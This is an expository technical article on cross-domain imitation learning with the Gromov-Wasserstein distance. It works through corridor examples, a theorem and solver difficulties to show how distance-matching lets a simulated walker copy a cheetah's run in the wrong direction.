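# Underdetermination of goals from a single demonstration: how symmetries can make a learner copy the wrong direction of motion

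## Learning a task from an expert with a different body

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which an artificial agent learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. It is called cross-domain when the expert's body or surroundings differ from the learner's. In *Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport*, Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker to imitate a single recording of a simulated cheetah running. Depending on the random seed (the number that fixes the chance choices made during training), the walker learned to move like the cheetah either forward or backward. By their analysis, the training objective does not distinguish between the two. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence fits incompatible hypotheses equally well, in this case two hypotheses about which way to run.

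### The terms, on one running body

The cheetah is one of the simulated bodies in *DeepMind Control Suite* (2018), a benchmark by Tassa, Doron and colleagues. It has one back leg and one front leg and moves in a vertical plane, so it can travel in only two directions. Its state is a list of 17 numbers, the positions and velocities of its parts, and its action is a list of six numbers that drive its joints. Both counts come from *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), which uses the same bodies. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and action. Training leaves the body unchanged and adjusts the policy, a rule that assigns to each state a probability for every action.

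Nothing so far makes running better than lying down. That comes from the reward, a number attached to each pair of state and action. In the cheetah's run task the reward rises in proportion to forward velocity, up to a cap of 10 metres per second. The return adds up the rewards over time and discounts the later ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The states, actions, physics, starting states, reward and discount factor together make up a Markov decision process. It is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the body reached the current state.

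*Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2020) defines a domain as a Markov decision process without its reward. A domain describes the body and its surroundings, but not what the body should do. A task is a domain together with a reward, so one domain can have many tasks. In *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), for example, the cheetah's forward and backward running tasks have the same physics, and their rewards differ only in the sign of the velocity term.

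A demonstration is a recording of the expert's states and actions, $s_1, a_1, s_2, a_2, \dots, s_T, a_T$, without the rewards. A learner that has the cheetah's demonstration therefore has the gait in full detail but no record of the rewards it earned.

Often the useful thing about a recording is how much time the expert spends where. The occupancy measure of a policy π captures this:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

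In words, it is the discounted time that the policy spends in state *s* taking action *a*. Suppose a simplified cheetah has two states, stretched and gathered, with one action in each. It starts stretched and alternates between them, and γ = 0.9. The discounted time in the stretched state is 1 + 0.81 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26. The discounted time in the gathered state is 0.9 times that, or about 4.74, and the total is 10.

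A policy's expected return is the sum of each state-action pair's occupancy times its reward. Two policies with the same occupancy measure in the same domain therefore have the same expected return under every reward function, including the one the learner never observes.

### Three ways to learn from a demonstration

Behavioural cloning is the simplest method. It uses the demonstration as training examples and fits a function from each state to the expert's action. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (Zare, Kebria and colleagues, 2023) says that the method needs little computation and no knowledge of the physics, but that its errors tend to compound. If a cheetah trained this way stumbles slightly, it lands in a state that the expert never visited. With no example to follow there, it drifts further from the expert's behaviour.

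Matching occupancy measures deals with this by letting the learner practise. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained a policy against a classifier that learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The learner earns reward for pairs that the classifier mislabels, and reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error to increase its return. If even the best possible classifier does no better than chance, the two occupancy measures are the same. In practice, the expert's measure is known only from a finite recording, so in a large domain most pairs have a recorded occupancy of exactly zero. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching would then bar the learner from every pair that the expert happened not to visit, so practical methods aim to make the measures close rather than identical.

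Inverse reinforcement learning goes after the reward itself. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal, and then trains a policy on that reward. (Usually many reward functions qualify, which is a different ambiguity from the walker's.)

The last two approaches are more closely related than they look. Ho and Ermon showed that inferring a reward and then optimising it amounts, with suitable regularisation, to matching occupancy measures. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, still don't count the classifier method fully as inverse reinforcement learning, because it recovers no reward function. By that standard, the imitating walker's method doesn't fully count either, because it uses a pseudo-reward for resembling the cheetah and doesn't estimate the cheetah's reward.

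In their ordinary form, all three methods need the expert and the learner to share a state space. A cheetah and a walker don't, because the cheetah's state has 17 numbers and the walker's has 24. A policy cloned from the cheetah can't take a walker state as input. A classifier could tell cheetah pairs from walker pairs by counting the numbers in them, and subtracting one occupancy measure from the other makes no sense when they are defined on different sets. A reward inferred from the cheetah is defined only on cheetah states, so it has no value at a walker state.

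"Forward velocity" means something in both bodies, but only to someone who already knows which of the walker's 24 numbers corresponds to which of the cheetah's 17. Even the actions, which are six numbers for each body, don't line up by themselves, because the cheetah's drive a back leg and a front leg, while the walker's drive a left leg and a right leg.

### The correspondence problem

Zare and colleagues report that most research on imitation assumes that expert and learner have the same states and actions. In practice, roboticists can avoid a mismatch by having a person push the robot's arm through the motion or steer the robot by remote control, so that the recording is already in the robot's state space. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* (Ebner von Eschenbach, Manela and colleagues, 2020) lists both techniques as ways around the correspondence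 problem, which is the problem of establishing which of the learner's states and actions correspond to which of the expert's.

The roboticists Nehaniv and Dautenhahn named this the correspondence problem. They began work on it in 1998 and set it out in *The Correspondence Problem in Social Learning* (2002). In their framework, a correspondence pairs states of one body with states of the other, and sequences of actions with sequences of actions. Corresponding actions, begun in corresponding states, must lead to corresponding states. The pairing may be partial, and it may be many-to-many, since a robot may need several movements to match one movement of a human arm. The imitator must find a correspondence and then act to minimize the total dissimilarity between the two behaviours, summed step by step using an error measure *d*.

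In general, many correspondences exist between two bodies, and Nehaniv and Dautenhahn write that the evaluation of a match depends "very much on the error measure d". If *d* ignores states, only the movements count, and if it ignores actions, only the situations reached count. The choice of what to match matters even when the bodies don't differ. In their most everyday example, a woman faces another and raises her left arm. The imitator could raise her own left arm, or her right arm as a mirror would show it. Each is a good imitation under a different notion of what has to match.

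*Imitation With ALICE* (Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, 2002), a later paper from the same group, demonstrates the dependence using chess pieces as bodies, since each piece can move only in its own way. A king copying a queen takes a different path depending on whether the measure is straight-line distance or the larger of the two coordinate differences. A bishop copying a queen's move of three squares east can't reach the target square because it is the wrong colour. The best routes the paper's simple algorithm finds are northeast then southeast, or southeast then northeast. These routes are mirror images that end on the same square, and they score the same on the measure. The tie is harmless because it doesn't matter which of the two routes the bishop takes.

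Other ties can reverse the direction of the copied motion. In *Correspondence Mapping Induced State and Action Metrics for Robotic Imitation* (2007), Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn wrote correspondences as matrices of weights between the joints of two bodies. When a demonstrator swings its right arm to its left, one imitator uses the other arm, another uses the same arm with a weight of minus one, and a third does both. Each is a faithful copy under its own matrix. *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues, defines a "mirror displacement" measure for robots that rearrange blocks on a table. The measure is lowest when the robot moves a block by the exact opposite of the demonstrated displacement, so the ideal copy of a move ten centimetres to the right is a move ten centimetres to the left.

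In the block experiments, people chose the measure in advance, knowing the task, and the paper acknowledges that there may not always be a unique correct choice. A mirror image is acceptable when the designer asked for one, but nobody asked for the walker's reversed run, which the measure allowed.

### Simpler tasks as a dictionary, and doing without them

One could also try to learn the correspondence from data. Usually, the learner gets demonstrations by both bodies of some simpler tasks, called proxy tasks. It works out a translation from those and applies it to the task that only the expert has demonstrated. Early versions needed pairs of recordings aligned moment by moment, which takes a lot of work and is sometimes impossible. Kim and colleagues note that a child can imitate a running adult but can't keep up, so the two recordings won't align in time.

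Their own method keeps the proxy tasks, such as walking, running and jumping by both a human and a robot, but drops the pairing. It learns two maps, one from learner states to expert states and one from expert actions to learner actions. To act, the learner translates its current state into an expert state, feeds that to the expert's policy, and translates the resulting action into one for its own body. Training favours maps that make the learner do well at the proxy tasks and make its translated movements indistinguishable from the expert's real ones. Each additional task tends to rule out some maps that fitted the earlier ones, much as extra data narrows down a model in supervised learning. The remaining maps are therefore more likely to work on a new task.

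This approach requires demonstrations in the learner's own body. Someone must get the robot to walk and jump properly before it can learn anything from the human, and avoiding that sort of work was much of the appeal of cross-domain imitation. Fickinger and colleagues object that the requirement rules out imitating a new expert or transferring to a new robot. They wanted a method that needs one expert demonstration and nothing else.

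Without proxy tasks, no recorded data link a cheetah state to a walker state. What one can still compare is shape: how far apart the cheetah's state-action pairs lie from each other, against how far apart the walker's lie from each other. Fickinger and colleagues trained the walker to make these two patterns of distances agree, using a quantity called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. But a pattern of distances determines a set of points only up to an isometry, which is a one-to-one map φ that keeps every pairwise distance:

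$$d(\varphi(p), \varphi(q)) = d(p, q) \quad \text{for all points } p, q$$

Reflections are isometries, like shifts and rotations. We can plot three moments of a run in a plane, with forward velocity on the horizontal axis and the torso's height above its resting level on the vertical axis, in convenient units. If the moments are (5, 0), (8, 0) and (8, 4), the distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. Reflecting the plane in its vertical axis turns every velocity *v* into −*v* and leaves the heights unchanged. The points become (−5, 0), (−8, 0) and (−8, 4), but the distances are still 3, 4 and 5, because the difference between two velocities only changes sign and the distance formula squares it. Someone who knows only these distances can rebuild the triangle but can't tell which side of the axis it belongs on, and so can't tell whether the body is running forward or backward.

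## Comparing two behaviours by their internal distances

To measure how much two patterns of distances differ, we first need to match their points. We knew which corner was which in the triangle of three moments, but nobody has labelled which moments of a cheetah's run match which moments of a walker's. Fickinger and colleagues found a matching using optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another.

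### Moving weight, with and without a shared space

*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), compares optimal transport to reshaping one pile of sand into another. The effort depends on how much sand moves and how far it travels. When we compare two policies, each pile is a policy's occupancy measure, which describes how the policy's time is spread over state-action pairs. We rescale each measure to total 1 so that the piles are the same size. The Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to turn one pile into the other.

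Suppose an expert walks along a corridor marked with whole numbers that increase to the right, and visits positions 0, 1 and 3. One learner mirrors this walk and visits 0, −1 and −3. A slower learner visits 0, 1 and 2. For now we record only the positions and give each a weight of 1/3. The reward, which neither learner observes, is net movement to the right. Without discounting, the expert's return is 3, the mirrored learner's is −3 and the slower learner's is 2.

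We can turn the slower learner's pile into the expert's by moving the weight at position 2 one place to the right, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 1/3. For the mirrored learner, one plan with the least total movement takes −3 to 0, −1 to 1 and 0 to 3, which gives a distance of (3 + 2 + 3)/3, or 8/3. So the Wasserstein distance ranks the two learners in the same order as the reward does. But we could measure how far the learner's −3 is from the expert's 0 only because they walk in the same corridor. A cheetah's state-action pairs have 23 numbers each and a walker's have 30, so they share no space in which to measure such distances.

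The Gromov-Wasserstein distance combines the distances within each space with a coupling, which is a table with one row per expert point and one column per learner point. The entry $u_{xy}$ is the weight assigned to matching expert point *x* with learner point *y*. Each row must sum to the weight of its expert point, and each column to the weight of its learner point. *Comparison Results for Gromov–Wasserstein and Gromov–Monge Distances* (Mémoli and Needham, 2024) calls a coupling a soft correspondence, because a point may divide its weight among several points in the other space. In the corridor, a one-to-one matching is a coupling with three entries of 1/3 and six zeros. At the other extreme, the even coupling has 1/9 in every cell and matches every expert point equally with every learner point.

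The squared distance between an expert's weighted points *X* and a learner's weighted points *Y* is

$$\mathcal{GW}^2(X, Y) = \min_{u \in \mathcal{U}(\mu_X, \mu_Y)} \sum_{x, x' \in X} \; \sum_{y, y' \in Y} \left| d_X(x, x') - d_Y(y, y') \right|^2 u_{xy}\, u_{x'y'}$$

Here $d_X(x, x')$ is the distance between two of the expert's points and $d_Y(y, y')$ is the distance between two of the learner's. If *x* is matched with *y* and *x′* with *y′*, the two distances should agree, and the squared difference measures their disagreement. The product $u_{xy} u_{x'y'}$ multiplies this by the weights on both matches. The weights on the two sets of points are $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$, and $\mathcal{U}(\mu_X, \mu_Y)$ is the set of all couplings consistent with them. The minimum is the smallest total mismatch over these couplings. No term subtracts an expert point from a learner point, so *X* and *Y* can have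 different numbers of dimensions.

### The corridor, pairing by pairing

The expert's positions are 0, 1 and 3, so the distances between them are 1 (from 0 to 1), 2 (from 1 to 3) and 3 (from 0 to 3). If we match the mirrored learner's positions 0, −1 and −3 with the expert's, in that order, the learner's distances are also 1, 2 and 3. The differences between matching distances are all zero, and a sum of squares can't be lower than zero, so the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero.

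The slower learner's positions lie 1, 1 and 2 apart, so no matching makes all the differences zero. Three points allow six one-to-one matchings. Each pair of points appears in the sum twice, once in each order, each time with a weight of 1/3 × 1/3. The squared mismatch is therefore 2/9 times the sum of the three squared differences.

| Learner positions matched to expert's 0, 1, 3 | Learner distances set against 1, 2, 3 | Squared differences | Squared mismatch |
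| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 4/9 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 2 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 4/9 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 + 0 + 4 | 8/9 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1, 2, 1 | 0 + 0 + 4 | 8/9 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 12/9 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 1 + 1 + 4 | 12/9 |

The lowest value is 4/9, so the distance is 2/3. Dividing a point's weight among several partners doesn't give a lower value. With straight-line distances, the mismatch is a concave function of the coupling, so along the line between any two couplings it is lowest at one of the ends. Some corner of the set of couplings therefore attains the minimum, and when both sides have the same number of equally weighted points, the corners are the one-to-one matchings. Mémoli and Needham prove a result of this kind for a class of similarity functions, and cite an earlier one by Titouan Vayer for a class that includes straight-line distances.

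By this measure, the mirrored learner is a perfect imitator and the slower learner is not, although the mirrored learner has a much lower return. Training to minimise the distance would therefore favour the mirrored behaviour, with a return of −3, over the slower one, with a return of 2.

Recording actions as well as states doesn't separate the mirrored learner from the expert. Let the action be the length and direction of the next step, with 0 for standing still. The expert's state-action pairs are then (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the mirrored learner's are (0, −1), (−1, −2) and (−3, 0). Both sets have straight-line distances of √2, √8 and √10 between their pairs, because flipping signs preserves distances, as it did in the triangle, so the mirrored learner's distance from the expert stays at zero. The slower learner's pairs are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0), and its squared distance from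 the expert rises from 4/9 to about 0.67.

### What leaves the distance unchanged

Other changes to the expert's walk also cost nothing. The table returns to positions only, listed in the order of the visits.

| Positions | Change to the expert's walk | Return | Squared distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 3 | none | 3 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 8 | shifted | 3 | 0 |
| 0, −1, −3 | reflected | −3 | 0 |
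| 3, 1, 0 | reversed in time | −3 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 2 | last step shortened | 2 | 4/9 |
| 0, 2, 6 | stretched to twice the length | 6 | 28/9 |

The shift is harmless here because the reward depends only on net movement. If the reward were for standing at position 3, the shifted learner would earn nothing, even though its distance from the expert would still be zero. So whether an invariance does harm depends on the reward, which the learner doesn't have.

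Stretching the walk is not an isometry, and it produces the largest distance in the table along with the highest return. The large distance is reasonable, since an imitation method aims to match the expert rather than outdo it. But this sensitivity to scale also makes the result depend on units. If we record one body's positions in metres and the other's in feet, two identical walks no longer match. Fickinger and colleagues used the plain Euclidean distance on state-action pairs in all their experiments. This combines joint angles, velocities and actions in one sum of squares, where whichever has the largest numerical range counts most. Zhu and colleagues advise practitioners to normalise such mixed units first.

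In more than one dimension, rotations also preserve distances. A rotation of the cheetah's 23-dimensional space can mix a joint angle with a velocity or an action. Most of these transformations produce motions that no body could perform. In the corridor, flipping the signs of the actions alone gives the pairs (0, −1), (1, −2) and (3, 0), which have the same distances between them as the expert's pairs. But a step of −1 from position 0 leads to −1, not 1, so no walk produces those pairs. The physics rules out many isometries in this way, but not the mirrored walk, because the corridor works the same in both directions.

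The formula ignores order in time because it contains positions and weights but no time variable. Fickinger and colleagues concede this in a footnote, and their conclusion lists metrics that respect time as future work. The same weakness affects many methods that compare whole trajectories by ordinary transport. Zhu and colleagues say such methods treat a trajectory as a "bag of states", which records the states that occurred but not their order, so a run and its reversal may match.

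Including actions restores some of this information. The walk from 3 to 1 to 0 has the state-action pairs (3, −2), (1, −1) and (0, 0), and its squared distance from the expert is about 0.12 instead of zero. That is still much less than the slower learner's 0.67. Discounting would also preserve some information about order, because a discounted occupancy measure weights earlier steps more heavily. In practice, however, Fickinger and colleagues weight every recorded step equally, which removes this effect.

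Mémoli and Needham state that the Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero exactly when some one-to-one map between the two sets of points preserves both the distances between points and their weights. Fickinger and colleagues define isometric policies by the distances alone, then say that two policies are isometric if and only if their Gromov-Wasserstein distance is zero. Strictly, this equivalence also requires the weights to match. A policy that lingers at one position can visit the same points as a policy that doesn't, yet have a positive Gromov-Wasserstein distance from it. The equivalence holds for two recordings of equal length in which no state-action pair repeats, because then all the weights are equal.

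### Turning the distance into a reward

The obvious way to reduce the distance would be to compute how it changes with each parameter of the policy and adjust the parameters accordingly. That requires derivatives through the body's physics, which are usually unavailable. Gromov-Wasserstein Imitation Learning, or GWIL, instead converts the distance into a reward for each step and hands the rest of the problem to reinforcement learning. It starts from one expert recording, a distance function for each body's state-action pairs, and an untrained policy. Training then repeats four steps until the policy settles:

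1. The learner runs its current policy for one episode and records its states and actions.
2. A solver searches for the best coupling θ* between the expert's $T_E$ recorded steps, each with weight $1/T_E$, and the learner's $T_A$ steps, each with weight $1/T_A$.
3. Each of the learner's steps receives a pseudo-reward, equal to minus its share of the total mismatch.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called soft actor-critic updates the policy to earn more pseudo-reward.

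If $z^E_i$ is the expert's *i*-th state-action pair and $z^A_j$ the learner's *j*-th, the pseudo-reward is

$$r(z^A_j) = -\sum_{i, i'} \sum_{j'} \left| d_E(z^E_i, z^E_{i'}) - d_A(z^A_j, z^A_{j'}) \right|^2 \theta^*_{ij}\, \theta^*_{i'j'}$$

This is the Gromov-Wasserstein sum with one learner step, *j*, held fixed. The derivation produces a factor of $T_A$, which Fickinger and colleagues drop because it is the same for every step. Over an episode, the pseudo-rewards add up to minus the squared distance.

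This example uses only positions and the matching that pairs the slower learner's 0, 1 and 2 with the expert's 0, 1 and 3. Position 0 is the right distance from position 1 but one unit too close to position 2, so its pseudo-reward is −1/9. Position 1 gets the same. Position 2 is one unit too close to both of the others and gets −2/9. The three add up to −4/9, as they should. The largest penalty falls on position 2, which is the wrong one. If the learner goes to 3 instead, all three penalties vanish.

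A second matching has the same mismatch, though. It pairs the learner's 2, 1 and 0 with the expert's 0, 1 and 3, which gives position 0 a penalty of −2/9 and position 2 a penalty of −1/9. The walk that removes the penalties while keeping positions 1 and 2 now visits −1, 1 and 2, which is the expert's pattern facing left. Because the slower learner's positions are evenly spaced, they look the same from either end, and an arbitrary choice between the two tied matchings decides which end gets the larger penalty. Aramayo-Carrasco, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2023) describe the general problem in *Uncovering Challenges of Solving the Continuous Gromov-Wasserstein Problem*. When one of the spaces has a symmetry, the best map may not be unique, and they suggest that this can make a solver unstable.

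The same position can also receive different pseudo-rewards in different episodes, because the formula compares each step with the rest of the episode. The mirrored learner receives zero at −1, but a learner that visits −1 during a different walk may receive a penalty there. Zhu and colleagues note that a related method, which labels recorded data by ordinary transport, can likewise give one state different labels in different episodes.

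Soft actor-critic trains two neural networks together. The critic estimates the return from taking an action in a state, and the actor learns to favour actions with high estimated returns, with a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The algorithm treats the pseudo-reward like any other reward.

Fickinger and colleagues give a short proof that a policy trained on the pseudo-reward minimises the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The proof uses the identity that any policy's average pseudo-reward, computed with that policy's own best coupling, equals minus its squared distance from the expert. This identity is correct, so the pseudo-reward measures the intended quantity. But the coupling changes whenever the policy changes, and the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward. The proof therefore identifies the policies that score best but does not show that training will reach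 one of them.

Nothing in the loop shows which way is forward. In the corridor, the mirrored learner receives a pseudo-reward of zero, the highest possible value, at every step, so further training gives it no incentive to reverse direction.

### Why the best coupling is hard to find

With three points on each side, we could check every one-to-one matching. With ten there are about 3.6 million, and with a hundred about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷, so solvers have to search by gradual improvement. That search is reliable only when the problem has a helpful structure, such as convexity. In a convex minimisation problem, a blend of two best solutions is also a best solution, and a search that keeps reducing the value ends at the lowest one. Finding a coupling is not a convex problem, since an equal blend of the slower learner's two best matchings has a squared mismatch of 16/9, four times that of either matching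 alone.

*Note on computational complexity of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance* (2024) proves that the problem is non-convex for any two finite sets of points, not only in the corridor. At the time, its author knew of no proof that the problem was also NP-hard. If a problem is NP-hard, a fast method for every instance of it would yield fast methods for a large family of problems that have none so far. *A Note on the NP-Hardness on Quadratic Optimization over Doubly Stochastic Matrices* (2026) proves NP-hardness for the squared version, which GWIL uses, and cites an independent proof that covers other exponents.

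Fickinger and colleagues used the conditional gradient method. This solver starts from some coupling and calculates how much the mismatch would change if each entry grew slightly. It then solves an ordinary transport problem with those changes as the costs, and moves the coupling towards the solution. *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms* (2026) says that each of these transport problems takes time proportional to the cube of the number of points, and that methods of this type find a local minimum in polynomial time. Fickinger and colleagues point out that the computation needed to find the coupling depends on how many time steps the recordings contain, not on the dimensions of the two bodies, so the numbers of joints and sensors hardly matter.

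A local minimum is a coupling that no small change improves. The corridor has one at the matching that pairs the slower learner's 1, 0 and 2 with the expert's 0, 1 and 3. Its squared mismatch is 8/9, twice the best value, but shifting a little weight towards any of the other five matchings increases it. A conditional gradient solver that starts at this matching will not leave it. If the solver starts from the even coupling, it can reach one of the two best matchings in a single step.

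One remedy is to start the solver from several points and keep the best result. *Gromov-Wasserstein and optimal transport* (2025) proposes this and reports that it works better than the alternatives it examined. Another common approach, entropic regularisation, adds a term that favours spread-out couplings, which turns the problem into a series of easier ones. Aramayo-Carrasco and colleagues caution that this procedure may not converge.

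They also tested how well existing solvers recover a known matching, using word and voice embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or speakers. They varied how many points in one training set had their true partner in the other. With 3,000 points on each side, most of the solvers did well when every point had a partner, but accuracy fell sharply as fewer points had one. A walker's early, flailing episodes presumably contain few true partners for the moments of a cheetah's run, so the result raises some concern about GWIL. The concern is limited because those solvers had to learn a map that also worked on new points, whereas GWIL only has to score the current episode.

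The solver can overestimate the distance between learner and expert but not underestimate it, because every valid coupling gives a mismatch at least as large as the minimum. In training, a good episode may therefore earn a worse pseudo-reward than it should. If the solver finds a mismatch of zero, the true distance is also zero. A better solver would make the pseudo-rewards more accurate, but it would still give the mirrored learner a perfect score, because the mirrored learner's true distance from the expert is zero.

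### Where the method stands among its relatives

Most of the transport-based imitation methods in the survey by Zhu and colleagues compare expert and learner in a shared space. Some compute a reward during training, as GWIL does, and others use a coupling to attach rewards to data already collected. The survey's summary of imitation methods lists only GWIL under cross-domain imitation. It also lists GWIL with solvers that use entropic regularisation, but Fickinger and colleagues say they used no such regulariser in their experiments.

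The survey discusses whether elaborate couplings are worthwhile. It cites Dong, Omori and Ross (2026), who found that when a learner trains on existing data, measuring each state's distance to the nearest expert state works about as well as optimal transport, provided the learning algorithm is well tuned. This method doesn't work for a walker imitating a cheetah, because finding the nearest expert state requires a distance between their two state spaces.

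Zhu and colleagues recommend the Gromov-Wasserstein distance only when no sensible distance between the domains exists. When a shared representation can be built, they consider ordinary optimal transport simpler and usually more stable. They also list as a limitation of GWIL that it recovers behaviour only up to an isometry, so the recovered behaviour can be suboptimal.

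## What "optimal up to an isometry" guarantees

The limitation that Zhu and colleagues list comes from a theorem about GWIL. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the method recovers an optimal policy up to an isometry under strict conditions, one of which is that the expert and the learner have matching rewards. Even under these conditions, a policy that is optimal up to an isometry can receive no reward.

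### What the theorem assumes

The theorem compares two complete tasks, the expert's and the learner's. It assumes that a one-to-one map φ pairs the expert's states with the learner's states, and that a second map ψ pairs their actions. Both maps are isometries. Three conditions must also hold for all states *s* and *s′* and every action *a*:

$$R_E(s,a) = R_A(\varphi(s), \psi(a))$$

$$P_E(s' \mid s,a) = P_A(\varphi(s') \mid \varphi(s), \psi(a))$$

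$$p_E(s) = p_A(\varphi(s))$$

The subscript *E* marks the expert and *A* the learner. The condition on *R* requires corresponding state-action pairs to earn the same reward. The condition on *P* requires corresponding actions, taken in corresponding states, to lead to corresponding next states with the same probability. The condition on *p* requires episodes to be equally likely to start in corresponding states.

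Suppose the expert's policy is optimal and no learner policy has a smaller Gromov-Wasserstein distance from it than the trained one. Then, by the theorem, the trained policy is isometric to an optimal policy for the learner's task. In the theorem, the distance between two state-action pairs is the distance between their states plus the distance between their actions. The experiments used the Euclidean distance, but the argument still holds because maps that preserve state distances and action distances separately also preserve their Euclidean combination.

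Nobody has to supply φ or ψ. They only have to exist, and Fickinger and colleagues count this as a strength of the method.

A corridor of seven cells, numbered −3 to 3, is enough to test the theorem. Each episode starts in cell 0 and ends when the walker reaches either end. The two actions are a step to the right (+1) and a step to the left (−1). The only reward is 1, for reaching cell 3. The optimal policy takes three steps to the right, so its state-action pairs are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1). If the learner has an identical corridor with the same goal, and φ and ψ are identity maps, all three conditions hold.

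### The proof in four steps

The proof first constructs a candidate policy for the learner. It takes the expert's occupancy measure and moves it across with φ and ψ, so that each of the learner's state-action pairs receives the discounted time that the expert spends in the corresponding pair. At this point the result is only a table of numbers, and perhaps no policy in the learner's domain could produce it. Some policy can produce such a table exactly when the numbers satisfy a balance equation at every state:

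$$\sum_{a} \rho(s,a) = p(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, \rho(s',a')$$

The left side is the total discounted time in state *s*. The right side is the probability of starting there plus the discounted time that flows in from other states. With γ = 0.9, the expert in the corridor spends a discounted time of 1 in cell 0 and 0.9 in cell 1. No episode starts in cell 1, so all of its time comes from cell 0, which contributes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The expert's measure satisfies the balance equation in the expert's domain, and the conditions on dynamics and starting states turn that equation, term by term, into the learner's version. So some learner policy, π*, has exactly the transported measure.

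Next comes the proof that π* is optimal. Corresponding pairs earn the same reward, so π* has the same return as the expert. If some other learner policy had a higher return, we could move its occupancy measure back to the expert's domain and obtain a policy that beats the expert's. But the expert's policy is optimal, so this can't happen. (The printed proof cites the starting-state condition at this point, but the argument needs the reward condition.)

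The third step uses the combined map, which sends (*s*, *a*) to (φ(*s*), ψ(*a*)). This map preserves the distance between any two state-action pairs, so π* is isometric to the expert's policy.

Finally, since π* is at distance zero from the expert, the smallest possible distance is zero, and the trained policy attains it by assumption. Some isometry χ therefore maps the pairs that the expert visits to the pairs that the trained policy visits. Mapping the pairs of π* back to the expert's pairs and then applying χ gives an isometry between an optimal policy and the trained one, which proves the theorem.

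### Where the guarantee stops

The proof uses the reward only to show that π* is optimal. It constructs π* itself, and training may find a different policy. The isometry χ follows from the zero distance alone. It covers only visited state-action pairs, may disagree with φ and ψ, and may match pairs that earn different rewards.

In the corridor, a policy that takes three steps to the left visits (0, −1), (−1, −1) and (−2, −1). Like the mirrored walk in the earlier corridor, this policy is at distance zero from the expert, so it is isometric to the optimal policy. It satisfies the theorem's conclusion but earns 0 instead of 1. The learner has the same body, corridor and goal as the expert, so a difference between bodies can't explain this result.

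The theorem also sets no lower limit on the return. Suppose reaching cell −3 carries a penalty of 100. Walking right is still optimal and the three conditions still hold. The leftward policy is still at distance zero from the expert, but it is now the worst policy available.

Without further assumptions, no proof could strengthen "isometric to an optimal policy" to "optimal". A second learner in the same corridor could have its goal at cell −3. The theorem would apply to it too, because a reflection that flips the sign of every cell and action meets all three conditions. Both learners have the same body and the same demonstration, and neither observes a reward, so any training method that uses only this information must train both in the same way. But one learner should walk right and the other left, so no policy is optimal for both.

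Further assuming that every policy isometric to an optimal one is itself optimal would guarantee that the learner's policy is optimal. Fickinger and colleagues make this assumption for their maze experiment, based on the maze's geometry.

The paper's definition of isometric policies also leaves out the weights, which are the shares of time a policy spends at each point. If two policies visit the same two points, one unit apart, but one splits its time evenly and the other splits it a quarter to three quarters, they are isometric under the definition, yet their squared distance is 3/8.

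This matters to the last step of the proof, which uses the isometry between π* and the expert's policy to infer that the distance between them is zero. That inference isn't valid in general, but it works here because the proof built π* by copying the expert's occupancy onto corresponding pairs, so the weights match as well.

With the weights restored, the theorem's conclusion is stronger, because the trained policy must also divide its discounted time among its pairs in the same proportions as an optimal policy. If neither policy repeats a pair and each always follows the same path, this fixes the order of the steps too. The pair visited at time *t* has a weight proportional to γᵗ, so no two weights are equal, and a map that keeps the weights must match each step with the step at the same time in the other path. This rules out a walk with its order reversed but still allows the mirrored walk,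 which visits its three pairs in the right order and with the right weights. In practice GWIL gives all recorded steps equal weight, so training doesn't benefit from this stronger condition.

With Euclidean distances, the theorem doesn't cover the cheetah and the walker, because no one-to-one map from a 17-dimensional space onto a 24-dimensional one preserves every distance. Fickinger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experiments go beyond the theorem in this way, and they rely on the results to show that the method still works. The theorem allows other distances, and one could choose them to make the right correspondence an isometry, but that would require already knowing the correspondence.

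### Symmetries of visited points, domains and tasks

The set of points that a policy visits, the learner's domain and the learner's task can each have symmetries. Only some of these symmetries can change the learner's return.

A symmetry of the visited points rearranges them without changing their distances or weights. If all steps have equal weight, exchanging the outer two of the expert's pairs (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) and leaving the middle one in place is a symmetry. The best coupling is then ambiguous, as it was for the slower learner's evenly spaced positions. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) studies how to match the internal representations of two models without paired examples. In that setting, the best couplings are exactly those given by maps that keep distances and weights, so the best coupling is unique only when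 the data have no symmetry besides the identity, the map that moves nothing. In the corridor, a perfect copy of the expert's walk has two best couplings with the original. The two couplings match different moments, but the copy visits the same pairs and has the same return under both.

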